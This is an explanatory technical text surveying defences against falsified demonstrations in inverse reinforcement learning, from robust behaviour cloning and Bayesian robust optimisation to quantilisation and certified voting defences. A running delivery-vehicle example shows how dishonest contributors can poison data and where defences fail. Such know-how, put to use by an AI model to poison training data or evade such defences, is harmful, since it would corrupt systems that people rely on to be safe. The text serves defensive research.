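The median ignores most of the data at each update. In *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning*, Hussein, Petrik and colleagues (2021) instead learned a weight for every demonstration. Like maximum-entropy IRL, their method chooses the most random policy that reproduces the demonstrated feature averages. It also gives each demonstration a weight between 0 and 1, choosing the weights that make this policy as predictable as possible. They reasoned that a false demonstration contradicts the others, so including it makes the fitted policy more random. The weights must add up to M, the number of demonstrations the developer is prepared to trust, because otherwise the algorithm could set every weight to zero.

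In a grid of 25 squares, the method gave two correct demonstrations equal weight and produced a fully accurate policy. When the researchers added adversarial demonstrations, the method gave them zero weight, but the policy was only 83% accurate. With random demonstrations, the policy was 92% accurate. The method could still identify random demonstrations when they outnumbered the correct ones.

Hussein and colleagues also tested the methods on two standard control tasks, driving an underpowered car out of a valley and swinging up a two-jointed pendulum. As they added adversarial demonstrations, performance fell for ordinary behaviour cloning and two versions of an IRL method but stayed steady for the robust method. Once adversarial demonstrations outnumbered correct ones, all the methods produced nearly random policies.

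This method could therefore treat a consistent manipulator as trustworthy. The delivery example shows when this can happen. Suppose every honest contributor squeezes past at a rate of 0.02, the calculation considers only the choice between waiting and squeezing past, and the company sets M to 18 contributors. The honest contributors' choices then have an entropy of 0.14 bits. Replacing two of them with the two dishonest contributors, who squeeze past half the time, would raise the entropy to 0.38 bits, so the method excludes the dishonest pair. If the pair squeezed past on every run, the entropy would rise to 0.55 bits, and the method would exclude them by a wider margin.

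Now suppose the company is very cautious and sets M to 2. Two contributors who always squeeze past are perfectly predictable, so their entropy is zero. The method therefore chooses them over any honest pair. The same happens if 12 of the 20 contributors always squeeze past and M is 8. If those 12 squeezed past only half the time, their entropy would be one bit and the method would choose the eight honest contributors. Low entropy is evidence of consistency, and a determined attacker may be more consistent than a careful driver who sometimes makes mistakes.

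Hussein and colleagues' policy uses its feature weights to score only the immediate action, without considering what follows, so the weights are not a reward in the IRL sense, although they look like one. An IRL version would use the demonstration weights when averaging the features and then compute the soft-optimal policy in the usual way. As with screening, the company should give each contributor a single weight.

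### Estimating which data to trust

*Robust Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning* (Zheng, Liu and Ni, 2014) infers a reward while assuming *sparse noise*, meaning that a small part of the recorded behaviour does not follow the reward. Like other Bayesian IRL methods, it assigns a probability to each possible reward instead of selecting one. According to Hussein and colleagues, the algorithm gives every data point a hidden weight and alternates between estimating the weights and refitting the reward. They object that it relies on task-specific prior assumptions, handles at most 10% random noise and cannot handle structured adversarial behaviour.

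A simplified calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the prior. Suppose the company assumes that a share q of the runs is noise and that a noisy run includes a close pass half the time. The pooled rate is 0.068, so the honest rate p must satisfy 0.068 = 0.5q + (1 − q)p. If the company correctly assumes q = 0.1, it obtains p = 0.02. If it assumes q = 0.05, it obtains p = 0.045, and at q = 0.136 the estimate reaches zero and the penalty has no upper limit. The company cannot tell from the pooled runs which assumption is right, but it can tell from the records of individual contributors, because 25 close passes in 50 runs is almost impossible for someone with a rate of 0.02.

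*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) uses several people's preferences between trajectories to learn a reward and each person's trust score. In a test with three reliable experts and one adversary, the standard algorithm reached the correct solution in about 16% to 39% of repetitions, while a stabilised version reached it in all of them. When the adversary always gave the wrong answer, the algorithm learned a negative score for the adversary and reversed the answers. When the adversary lied only sometimes, the score was close to zero or slightly positive, so those answers counted for little.

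Reversal works for comparisons because each has only two answers, so someone who always lies still reveals the truth. A demonstration has no single opposite. If a contributor passes too close to a pedestrian, the company learns not to copy the manoeuvre, but not whether a good driver would have waited, slowed down or taken another street. A trust score is therefore more useful for reducing the weight of a contributor's demonstrations than for reversing them.

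*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) handles suboptimal demonstrators by using the set of rewards that remain feasible. This may suit honest contributors with different levels of skill, but deliberate manipulation is a different problem. Methods for manipulated feedback still tend to need the developer to specify a limit on the manipulation. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), for instance, the learner is given an upper bound on the number of labels an attacker can reverse. The company would take its bound from the threat model, which allows for two dishonest contributors.

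### Keeping the usable parts of a demonstration

Someone who edits a stored file may spoil a few seconds of a good run. Dasgupta (2023), in *Divide and Repair*, tried to save the rest. The method uses behaviour cloning and a set of clean demonstrations:

1. Cut every demonstration into two or three equal segments.
2. Compare each segment with the corresponding clean segments, measuring how often they visit the same states and actions and how far apart their paths are.
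3. Use a trained classifier to accept or reject the segment.
4. Accept a rejected segment after all if its reward is nearly as high as that of a clean one, since it may show a new way of doing the task well.
5. Train a separate policy for each stage of the task and run the policies in sequence.

Dasgupta tested the method on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that must land on a pad. The attacks changed 30%, 60% or 90% of the actions in 30%, 60% or 90% of the demonstrations. The table gives some of the median scores for demonstrations cut in half.

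| Where the changes were | Demonstrations changed | Actions changed in each | Halves kept | Score before repair | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 30% | 30% | Both | 268.5 | 268.5 |
| End | 60% | 30% | First | 144.3 | 277.4 |
| End | 90% | 60% | First | −49.1 | 261.8 |
| Beginning | 60% | 30% | Neither | −227.5 | 268.8 |
| Beginning | 90% | 90% | Neither | −548.9 | 268.8 |

The scores after repair are impressive, but most of the protection in this test probably came from having a clean set large enough to learn the whole task. In all 12 cases where the method kept neither half, the final score was exactly 268.76, which suggests that the policy came from the clean demonstrations alone. Where the method kept one half, the score ranged from about 8 points below that to about 9 points above it. The usable segments might matter more if the clean set were small.

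An IRL developer would also be unable to label the classifier's training demonstrations as Dasgupta did, or to use step 4, because both require the true reward. Without step 4, the method discarded at least half of the usable material when 30% of the demonstrations had been changed, although the policy's score hardly fell. The company could instead train a classifier on its trusted set and on false runs made by its own testers. Maximum causal entropy IRL computes the probability of a demonstration one action at a time, so it could leave out the actions in a rejected segment and keep the others. But if the classifier tends to reject segments that contain close passes, the remaining data will make honest drivers look more cautious than they are.

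The company could also replace suspicious steps instead of removing them. Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, train generative models on the cleaner half of the data and use them to reconstruct the rest. They designed the method for sensor and control errors and assume that at least half of the samples are clean. They also warn that rare but essential steps, such as a robot arm grasping an object, can look like errors. Braking for a child would be just as rare in the delivery data. A reconstruction of that step would be the model's estimate of what people normally do at that point, so the company should not treat it as evidence of what a good driver wants.

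### When a minority becomes a local majority

All these methods need an honest majority of some kind, unless a trusted set takes its place. An honest majority in the whole dataset does not ensure one in every situation. Suppose the contaminated share of the dataset is still 10%, but only three of the 20 contributors recorded crossings at night, and two of those three are dishonest. The three contributors' close-pass rates at night are 0.02, 0.50 and 0.50, so the median is the dishonest contributors' rate of 0.50.

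The company would not find this problem by taking a median over all 20 contributors. That median is zero because 17 of them never drove at night and so made no close passes then. If the reward has a separate feature for close passes at night, the company must compute its average only from contributors who could have made one. If the reward has a single feature for all close passes, the night runs have less influence, but the vehicle can't learn that night crossings need more care.

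Maity and Mitra built this requirement into their method. When some agents can observe only part of an environment, the server combines reports on each state-action pair using only the agents that can observe it. More than half of those agents must be honest for every pair. If all of them are dishonest, no algorithm can recover the pair's value. The error bound also grows when fewer agents observe the rarest pair or when those agents visit it less often.

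Their work concerns agents that observe rewards, but the counting argument also applies to demonstrations. With at most two dishonest contributors, the company needs at least five different people in each important situation, so that at least three are honest. It should assign those people itself, because two dishonest contributors who choose when and where to drive can look for situations that few others record. The company can also use its staged demonstrations for situations that are too rare or too dangerous to assign.

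Real situations, however, do not come already sorted into categories. "Night crossing" might be too broad if the two dishonest contributors drive badly only at wet crossings outside schools. But if the categories are too narrow, each contains only one driver, and taking the median cannot protect against a dishonest one. The company has to decide which differences matter for safety, collect data on those, and accept that it must generalise across the rest.

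### When a small error in the behaviour model matters

A robust estimate removes the influence of a minority, but it does not correct mistakes that most honest drivers make. It also does not correct the algorithm's *behaviour model*, its assumption about how a person's reward leads to their actions. If this model is wrong, IRL can infer a poor reward even from perfectly estimated averages.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard behaviour models tolerate when the data are unlimited. An algorithm that assumes the demonstrator always acts optimally tolerates none. But an algorithm that uses the *Boltzmann-rational* model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely, will infer a reward whose best policies are correct, provided the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often.

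This agrees with the delivery example, where waiting was still the most common choice in the contaminated data and a newly trained vehicle still waited on familiar streets. The result gives no guarantee for the new district. Skalse and Abate prove that no standard model can guarantee the correct optimal policies once the same actions lead to different outcomes.

Getting the single best policy right is also a weak requirement. If the inferred reward must rank *all* policies correctly, the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models tolerate only one kind of error, a wrong setting for how random the demonstrator is. This error is equivalent to the harmless doubling of the weights, because a driver who cares twice as much looks the same as one who is half as random.

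In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. They proved that any error in the discount rate or in the assumed outcomes of actions, however small, can lead to a distance of 0.5 or more. (The *discount rate* determines how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one.) In 2022, they had expected that a nearly correct discount rate would still give a nearly correct reward.

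In reward shaping, a bonus for entering a state and a matching penalty for leaving it cancel out only if the algorithm assumes the right discount rate. Suppose the true rate is 0.99, the algorithm assumes 0.98 and the bonus is 1,000. The cancellation is then off by 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, as much as the delivery vehicle earns for a completed trip. The behaviour doesn't limit the size of the bonus, so the error can be arbitrarily large.

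Skalse and Abate also proved that a tiny change in the observed policy can correspond to an almost complete reversal of the reward. This happens when the demonstrator is nearly indifferent. For example, a driver whose reward weight on close passes is −0.01 makes a close pass 49.75% of the time, and one whose weight is +0.01 does so 50.25% of the time. Reversing the reward changes the behaviour by only half a percentage point.

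Manipulation is therefore most likely to reverse a preference where honest drivers are nearly evenly split. If honest drivers squeeze past 48% of the time, and manipulators who always squeeze past supply 10% of the data, the pooled rate is 53.2% and the inferred preference reverses. Where honest drivers squeeze past only 2% of the time, manipulators would have to supply about 49% of the data to reverse it. But they can weaken the penalty with far less data, and the weakened penalty was enough to make the vehicle take the short cut.

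These are worst-case results, and some depend on the algorithm being free to choose almost any reward. The company's three-feature reward contains no bonuses for entering states, so the shaping example cannot occur. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards for this reason, but add that the true reward must still be among them. If good drivers also care about cyclists and the company has no feature for cyclists, the restriction itself causes an error. The company must also protect its records of what each action led to. An attacker who alters recorded next states, as Hu and colleagues did in their experiment, could distort the outcomes the algorithm assumes without falsifying any demonstrated action.

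Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they began with a negative result for tasks with continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any set of demonstrations, there is a possible demonstrator who differs very little from the assumed model in every state, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. Their proof changes the demonstrator's probabilities only at the exact actions in the dataset, which they consider contrived and unlikely to arise from ordinary human biases.

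Their positive result assumes that the demonstrator's behaviour is *strongly log-concave* in the reward. Roughly, this means that raising the reward for an option never makes the person less likely to choose it, and that behaviour responds clearly enough to reveal the reward. The error in the inferred reward weights then satisfies

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × divergence

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It compares the demonstrator with the assumed model in the states the demonstrator visits. The constant c measures how strongly behaviour responds to the reward.

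Suppose all the delivery drivers are honest but slightly misjudge distances, so they squeeze past in 3% of runs instead of the 2% their reward should lead to. The divergence is 0.0022 and c is about 0.02, so the inferred penalty should be wrong by at most about 0.48. The actual error is 0.42, on a penalty of 3.9. Hong and colleagues tested simulated biases in grid worlds and the LunarLander game, as well as demonstrations from real people, and found that small errors in the behaviour model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

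That reassurance does not extend to the manipulated data. The two dishonest contributors squeeze past half the time whatever the true penalty for a close pass, so they always add 0.05 to the pooled rate. As the penalty grows, the pooled rate levels off at 0.05 instead of falling towards zero, and log-concavity fails. The inferred penalty is distorted most when the honest drivers squeeze past least often. If they did so only once in 1,000 runs, the penalty inferred from their runs alone would be 6.9, and the two dishonest contributors would reduce it to 2.9. In the original example, they reduced it from 3.9 to 2.6. Taking a median over contributors prevents this by removing the constant 0.05 before the algorithm fits the reward.

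Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the distance between reward weights, which does not show whether two rewards rank policies the same way. Weights of −0.01 and +0.01 are close together but rank policies in opposite orders, while doubling a reward can move its weights a long way without changing the ranking. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems do not have. Both objections matter less for a company with a few well-chosen features and clear preferences in its data. They are serious for a neural-network reward, where many different parameter settings fit the demonstrations equally well.

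The company can check how much this matters by refitting the reward under several plausible behaviour models, discount rates and limits on ρ. It should compare the resulting trade-offs, not the raw weights. If the time saving required before the vehicle accepts a close pass ranges from 18 to 22 minutes across the refits, the vehicle declines the 15-minute short cut under all of them. If it ranges from 12 to 25 minutes, the demonstrations don't determine whether the vehicle should take the short cut, and the company should either collect more evidence about that choice or train a policy that accounts for the uncertainty.

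## Choosing a policy when the reward remains in doubt

If the delivery company's refits differ on the 15-minute short cut, it can keep every plausible reward and look for a policy that performs acceptably under all of them. This changes how the policy is trained but leaves the demonstrations as they are.

### A probability for every reward

*Bayesian IRL*, which gives each possible reward a probability, dates from 2007, when Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated the demonstrator's actions as evidence in the ordinary statistical sense. The developer starts with a *prior*, a probability for each reward before seeing any data, and updates it to a *posterior*:

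posterior(R) ∝ prior(R) × product over all recorded steps of P(action | state, R)

P comes from the Boltzmann-rational model. The prior can express outside knowledge, for example that most states carry almost no reward. For most problems the posterior has no exact formula, so the algorithm takes a random walk through the possible rewards, spends more time where the posterior is high, and returns a sample of those it visited. The approach can cover other unknowns too. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) jointly infer the reward and the expert's beliefs about how the environment works.

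Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy that is best for the posterior mean reward also has the highest expected return, because a policy's return is linear in the reward. A developer who cares only about average performance can therefore ignore the rest of the posterior. However, the chosen policy may still be disastrous under a reward with a 10% chance of being true.

### Scoring a policy by its worst cases

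Suppose the company reduces its posterior to three rewards, with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Close passes matter little under the first, more under the second and a great deal under the third. A fast policy scores 7, 4 and −20 under the three rewards, and a cautious policy scores 4, 3 and 1. The fast policy has the higher mean score, 3.7 against 3.5.

*Value at risk* at the 10% level is the score that a policy reaches or exceeds with 90% probability. This measure also favours the fast policy, at 4 against 3 for the cautious one, because it does not account for how bad the remaining cases are. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average score over the worst 10% of cases, which is −20 for the fast policy and 1 for the cautious one.

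Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, proposed a method, BROIL, that chooses the policy with the highest value of

λ × mean score + (1 − λ) × CVaR

The developer chooses λ, between 0 and 1, and α, which defines the tail (α = 0.9 means the worst 10%). In the example, the cautious policy scores higher for every λ below about 0.99, because it is only 0.2 points worse on the mean but 21 points better in the tail.

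If there are finitely many states and actions, and the developer knows what each action leads to, the search becomes a *linear programme*, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly:

1. Draw a sample of N rewards from the posterior.
2. Describe a policy by u(s, a), the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, counting later visits for less. These numbers cannot be negative, and the visits to each state must match the starts there plus the arrivals from other states.
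3. Compute the policy's score under each sampled reward, which is a weighted sum of the u(s, a).
4. Introduce a cut-off score σ and write CVaR as the largest value, over all σ, of σ − (average shortfall below σ)/(1 − α).
5. Maximise the whole objective over u and σ together. The probability of action a in state s is then u(s, a) divided by the total visits to s.

With a cut-off of 4, the fast policy has an average shortfall of 0.1 × 24 = 2.4, which gives 4 − 2.4/0.1 = −20, the same value as before. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

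The score can be the policy's return or its *baseline regret*, which Brown and colleagues define as the policy's return minus the demonstrator's return under the same reward. They compared the two scores in a small grid of red and white cells, using Bayesian IRL on a single demonstration that kept to white cells on its way to the exit. The demonstrator never visited the top right corner, from which the shortest way out crosses red cells. As with the delivery vehicle's new district, the data don't show how bad the shortcut is.

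The policy optimised for the mean reward took the short cut. With a small λ, the baseline-regret version avoided red cells, because a policy that crosses red does worse than the demonstrator under any reward that penalises red. With λ = 0, the version based on plain return crossed one red cell, because some plausible rewards also penalised white cells, which made a long detour risky too. Both versions did much better over the posterior than maximum-entropy IRL and LPAL, an older method that plans for the worst possible reward.

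Another test used no demonstrations, only a prior over the costs of repairing an ageing machine or leaving it alone. The policy optimized for the mean reward never repaired the machine. The policy optimized with λ = 0 and α = 0.99 always repaired it in the oldest of four states and sometimes did so in two of the others.

If some demonstrations are false, they can distort the baseline, so the delivery company should compute it from its trusted set. A baseline computed from the company's pooled data would be 0.92 too low under the true weights. This error grows with the penalty on close passes, so the baseline would be furthest below its correct value under the rewards that punish careless driving most.

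### Larger problems and better posteriors

A linear programme cannot handle continuous movements or unknown dynamics. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) adapted BROIL to tasks with these features. Its algorithm, PG-BROIL, runs the current policy, scores the same runs under every sampled reward, and finds the cut-off σ. It then adjusts the policy to improve its return, giving extra weight to the rewards under which the policy scores at or below σ.

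The PG-BROIL experiments used rewards inferred from people's preferences between demonstrations, so their results are for preference-based reward learning rather than standard IRL. In one task, a simulated robot had to pick up rubbish while staying out of a grey border, and three pairs of demonstrations left its reward ambiguous. PG-BROIL collected 8.4 pieces per episode, compared with 3.4 for behaviour cloning and 1.6 for a policy trained on the mean reward under the same posterior. In a reaching task, no demonstration entered a region of unknown value. PG-BROIL spent 1.7 steps per episode there, compared with 13.5 for the mean-reward policy, and also spent slightly longer at the target.

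Javed and colleagues reported the rubbish-collecting result for the best λ they tried, but a developer who doesn't know the true reward could not choose λ that way. Training also sometimes became unstable near λ = 0. In a navigation task, the policy for λ = 0 had a worse mean and CVaR than the policy for λ = 0.2. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) applies a similar idea to a robot that avoids terrain whose reward is very uncertain.

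All these methods need a good posterior, which takes a lot of computation to obtain. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) reduced this computation by estimating a distribution over the long-run values of actions and deriving the rewards from it. Deriving the values from the rewards would require solving a planning problem for every candidate reward. Their method, QVIRL, is the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels, and it matched strong imitation methods on the video game Pong.

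To measure how much CVaR helps, they also scored policies on 100 random grid worlds, each with five short honest demonstrations. A random policy scored 0, and the best policy under the true reward scored 100. A slow but accurate sampling method provided the reference posterior.

| Posterior used for planning | Policy optimised for | Score under true reward | Mean score over reference posterior | Worst 10% of reference posterior |
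|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sampling | Mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Slow sampling | CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | Mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL | CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, an earlier fast method | Mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, an earlier fast method | CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

With QVIRL, planning for the worst 10% lost about 17 points on the posterior mean and improved the tail by less than one point, well within the sampling error. AVRIL was badly overconfident, with 90% intervals that contained the true reward only 52% of the time. Planning for the worst 10% helped a great deal with AVRIL, but the resulting policy still did far worse than one that maximised the mean of a good posterior.

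### When false data remove the true reward

Manipulated demonstrations can produce a precise but wrong posterior. In the three-reward example, suppose that the third reward is the true one, and that manipulated demonstrations cut its weight from 0.1 to 0.001 and raise the first weight to 0.799. For the fast policy, the worst 10% then consists almost entirely of the second reward and averages (0.001 × −20 + 0.099 × 4)/0.1 = 3.76.

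| | Fast policy | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, original weights | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Worst 10%, original weights | −20 | 1 |
| Mean, after manipulation | 6.37 | 3.80 |
| Worst 10%, after manipulation | 3.76 | 2.98 |

The fast policy scores higher on both measures, although it would still score −20 in use. Planning for the worst 10% favours the cautious policy only if the third reward has a weight above about 0.0045. Planning for the worst 1% favours the cautious policy again, by 2.8 to 1.6, but this smaller tail helps only if the attacker has left some weight on the true reward.

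Under the usual model, with no strong prior, the delivery dataset leaves very little doubt about the reward. The 68 close passes in 1,000 runs are about 10¹⁵ times more likely at the pooled rate of 0.068 than at the honest rate of 0.02. The time that a close pass must save has a posterior mean of about 13.5 minutes and a standard deviation of about 0.65 minutes. Averaged over the most demanding 10% of the posterior, the required saving is 14.6 minutes, so a vehicle that plans for that tail still takes a short cut that saves 15 minutes. For the most demanding 1%, the average rises to 15.2 minutes and the vehicle declines the short cut. If the company collected ten times as much data from the same contributors, the posterior would narrow, the 1% figure would fall to about 14 minutes, and the vehicle would take the short cut again.

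Brown and colleagues acknowledge that BROIL is not explicitly robust to bad demonstrations, but it can use any posterior, including one that allows for them. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists several behaviour models, including the sparse-noise model of Zheng, Liu and Ni, which allows for occasional lapses.

The delivery company would do better to model dishonest contributors. Suppose it gives each contributor a 10% chance of being dishonest, and assumes that a dishonest contributor's close-pass rate could be anything from 0 to 1. A contributor with 25 close passes in 50 runs is then almost certainly dishonest. The posterior is based on the other 18 contributors and centres on 20 minutes, with a 95% range of roughly 17.6 to 22.4, so the vehicle does not take the short cut.

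The contamination model does little harm when the false runs stand out, since the company loses only a tenth of its evidence. It does more harm if an honest driver has an unusual route, because it may discount the only evidence about that route. It also misses careful attackers, since it still gives a contributor who makes four close passes in 50 runs about an 87% chance of being honest.

Another remedy is to set a minimum weight, or *floor*, for each reward on a list of hazards, whatever the demonstrations suggest. With a floor of 0.005 for the third reward, the cautious policy again scores higher on the worst 10%, by 2.9 to 2.8. If the demonstrations were in fact honest and the third reward was as improbable as they suggested, the company would average 3.80 instead of 6.37, a loss of about 2.6 points per run. With the original weights, the loss from caution was only 0.2. The company also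 has to write the list from knowledge that contributors cannot influence, such as traffic law or its staged demonstrations, and the floors do not protect against hazards missing from the list.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik et al., 2026) replaces the single posterior with a set of plausible distributions, because CVaR offers no protection when the estimated distribution is wrong. The method plans for the worst distribution in the set, which is wider where there are fewer similar training examples. In classification and reinforcement learning, the method avoided catastrophic decisions and lost little average performance.

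They did not test IRL or manipulated data, and their method of building the set suggests a weakness. The set includes only distributions that fit the data nearly as well as the best one. It would exclude an honest rate that fits 10¹⁵ times worse, so it protects against missing evidence but not against plentiful false evidence. To cover manipulation, the company would have to build the set from its threat model.

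### Planning for the worst reward

In worst-case planning, the planner identifies every reward that could lie behind the data, given any manipulation the threat model allows. It then chooses the policy whose lowest score across those rewards is highest, regardless of how probable each reward is.

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how to choose a policy in ordinary reinforcement learning when an attacker has altered the reward function directly. Their attacker wants the learner to adopt a target policy and changes the reward as little as possible to make the target beat every alternative by at least a margin ε. Any alternative whose score the attacker had to lower therefore trails the target by exactly ε, because lowering it further would change the reward more than necessary. The true reward must equal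 the altered one plus unknown corrections in favour of those alternatives.

The defence looks for the policy that scores best under the altered reward, among those whose score could not fall if the reward were corrected. That policy's true score is therefore at least as high as its score under the altered reward. In a test environment with four states, the attacker's target policy had a true score of −0.42, the defence's policy scored 0.03, and the best possible policy scored 0.34.

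The defender must set an upper limit on ε. If the limit is too low, the defence returns the policy the attacker wanted. If it is too high and nobody has attacked, the defence may abandon an optimal policy. The later version, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023), adds that the guarantees depend on how the attacker measures the cost of a change and how much the defender knows about it.

A contributor who falsifies demonstrations does not leave this trace. They change the reward only indirectly, and two people with 100 runs between them have no reason to stop as soon as their preferred policy is just ahead. The general method still works if the company uses its limit on ρ instead of assuming that the attacker makes the smallest change needed.

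If up to a tenth of the runs may be false, and the company ignores who supplied each run, the honest close-pass rate could be anything from 0 to 0.076. At a rate of zero, the penalty for a close pass has no upper limit, so a vehicle that plans for the worst case would never accept one. It would turn down a short cut that saves an hour, losing 40 points under the true weights. Brown and colleagues object to worst-case methods for similar reasons, citing a car that never merges onto a busy motorway. It helps to narrow the set of possible rewards first. Using the trimmed mean of contributor averages keeps the time saving required to justify a close pass between 19.4 and 21.5 minutes, and planning for the worst of those rewards loses very little.

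### Staying close to a trusted policy

Worst-case planning fails if the true reward is missing from the set of candidate rewards. Keeping the policy close to one that people trust limits the damage from any wrong reward. Suppose the company requires that the vehicle be at most three times as likely as trusted drivers to take any given trajectory. If those drivers pass close to a pedestrian in 2% of runs, the vehicle can do so in at most 6%, even if the inferred reward strongly favours close passes.

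The same limit restricts improvement, because a good manoeuvre that drivers use in 1% of runs can appear in at most 3% of the vehicle's runs. The guarantee also applies only where trusted behaviour is known, so the company would need to record some trusted drivers in the new district before relying on it there.

### Limiting optimisation of a corrupt reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines what an agent can achieve if the reward it observes is false in some states. If any corruption is possible, then for every explanation of the observations there is another in which the good and bad states are swapped. Every policy's worst-case loss is therefore at least half the largest worst-case loss of any policy.

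A Bayesian agent can perform badly even when the number of corrupt states is limited. Everitt and colleagues constructed environments with only two corrupt states where the agent still misses almost all the true reward it could have earned. After exploring, it settles on the state that looks best given its beliefs, which in the worst case is a corrupt one. Those beliefs allow for false rewards, but the agent has no independent evidence about which rewards are false.

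Agents do better if they can check a state's reward from elsewhere. If at most q sources are corrupt, an agent can determine the true reward from either one source known to be safe or more than 2q sources of unknown reliability. Without a known safe source, guarding against two dishonest contributors again requires at least five people in each situation. Everitt and colleagues consider IRL a borderline case of this kind of checking, because a demonstrator's action mainly provides information about states reachable soon afterwards.

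Where checking is impossible, they recommend *quantilisation*, in which the agent picks at random among all the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of choosing the highest. If q of n states are corrupt and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a suitable threshold keeps the average loss per step to at most

1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

The upper bound on a quantilising agent's average regret is about 0.06 if 0.1% of states are corrupt, but 0.53 if 10% are. The proof assumes that the agent can remain in any state it chooses and that high rewards are common.

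In a grid-world test, one of 25 squares displayed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and the goal squares were worth 0.9. With four goals, a standard learner spent nearly all its time on the false square and averaged a true reward of 0.009, while quantilisation with the recommended threshold averaged 0.765. With only one goal, quantilisation averaged 0.049 with the same threshold and 0.378 with a much lower one. Results varied widely between runs because an unlucky draw leaves the agent on the false square.

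These were reinforcement learners, but the bound concerns choices made with a partly false reward, whatever the cause, so a developer could also apply it to an inferred reward. The condition on q is harder to meet in that case, because one wrong weight in the delivery vehicle's reward affects every situation that involves a close pass.

Randomisation also reduces harm only on average. If the short cut through the crowded street is one of ten routes above the threshold, the vehicle takes it on a tenth of its runs instead of all of them. That is still far too often when a close pass could injure someone. The company would therefore also need a safety limit that applies while the vehicle is driving, whichever route the policy selects.

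## Computing how many false demonstrations a system can withstand

A defence that stops every attack its developers tried may still fail against one they did not think of. The delivery company could have its own staff drive manipulated runs and find that the vehicle still declines the 15-minute short cut, but the result would cover only those runs. A *certificate* is a computed guarantee that covers every manipulation up to a stated size. For instance, it might guarantee that the vehicle will brake in a given situation whatever any four of the 20 contributors submit.

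A decision with such a guarantee can still be wrong. If a vehicle ignored its data and never braked, no number of false demonstrations would change its decision. Researchers therefore usually report *certified accuracy*, the share of test cases in which the answer is both correct and certified. An IRL developer can calculate this only for situations where the right action is already known, such as the company's staged demonstrations.

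### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed the method behind the first certificates for policies. They worked with image classifiers:

1. Compute a hash of each training example and use it to assign the example to one of k parts.
2. Train a separate classifier on each part.
3. Let the classifiers vote on each new image.

Adding or removing one example changes only one part, and so at most one vote, because the hash assigns each example to a part based on that example alone. If the developer assigned examples to parts in rotation, inserting one at the front would move all the others to different parts. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sorted the examples in each part and fixed the random seeds.

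Changing one vote can reduce the winner's lead by two, because the winner loses a vote and the runner-up may gain it. An attacker who can reach K parts therefore cannot change the answer if the lead exceeds 2K.

With more parts, the vote can tolerate more changes, up to half the number of parts (k/2), but each classifier learns from less data. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, 50 parts gave 70% accuracy, and half the test images had a correct answer that would not change after nine insertions or deletions in the training data. With 250 parts, accuracy fell to 56% and the number of tolerated changes fell from nine to five. With 1,000 parts, accuracy was 45%. Handwritten digits are easier to learn, and 1,200 parts gave 96% accuracy on them while tolerating 448 changes to 60,000 examples.

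### Voting policies

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from a fixed set of recorded trajectories that include rewards. COPA divides the dataset into parts by hashing whole trajectories, trains one policy on each part and chooses the action in each state by a vote among the policies. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes because the old one is removed from one part and the new one may be added to another.

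The researchers tested COPA on two Atari games, Freeway (crossing a busy road) and Breakout (bouncing a ball off a paddle to break bricks), and on Highway, a simulator in which a car drives through traffic. The table gives results for 50 parts and a standard learning algorithm.

| | Average changes tolerated per action | Average score, one policy trained on all the data | Average score, vote of 50 policies |
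|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 16.8 | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Breakout | 2.1 | 97.6 | 60.3 |
| Highway | 7.2 | 28.9 | 29.1 |

The Freeway policies mostly agree, because moving forward is nearly always right. Votes are often close in Breakout, which requires frequent changes of direction. Breakout scores also varied so much between runs that the apparent loss from splitting the data is uncertain. Even a unanimous vote of 50 policies tolerates only about 25 changes, which is 0.02% of the 121,892 Freeway trajectories.

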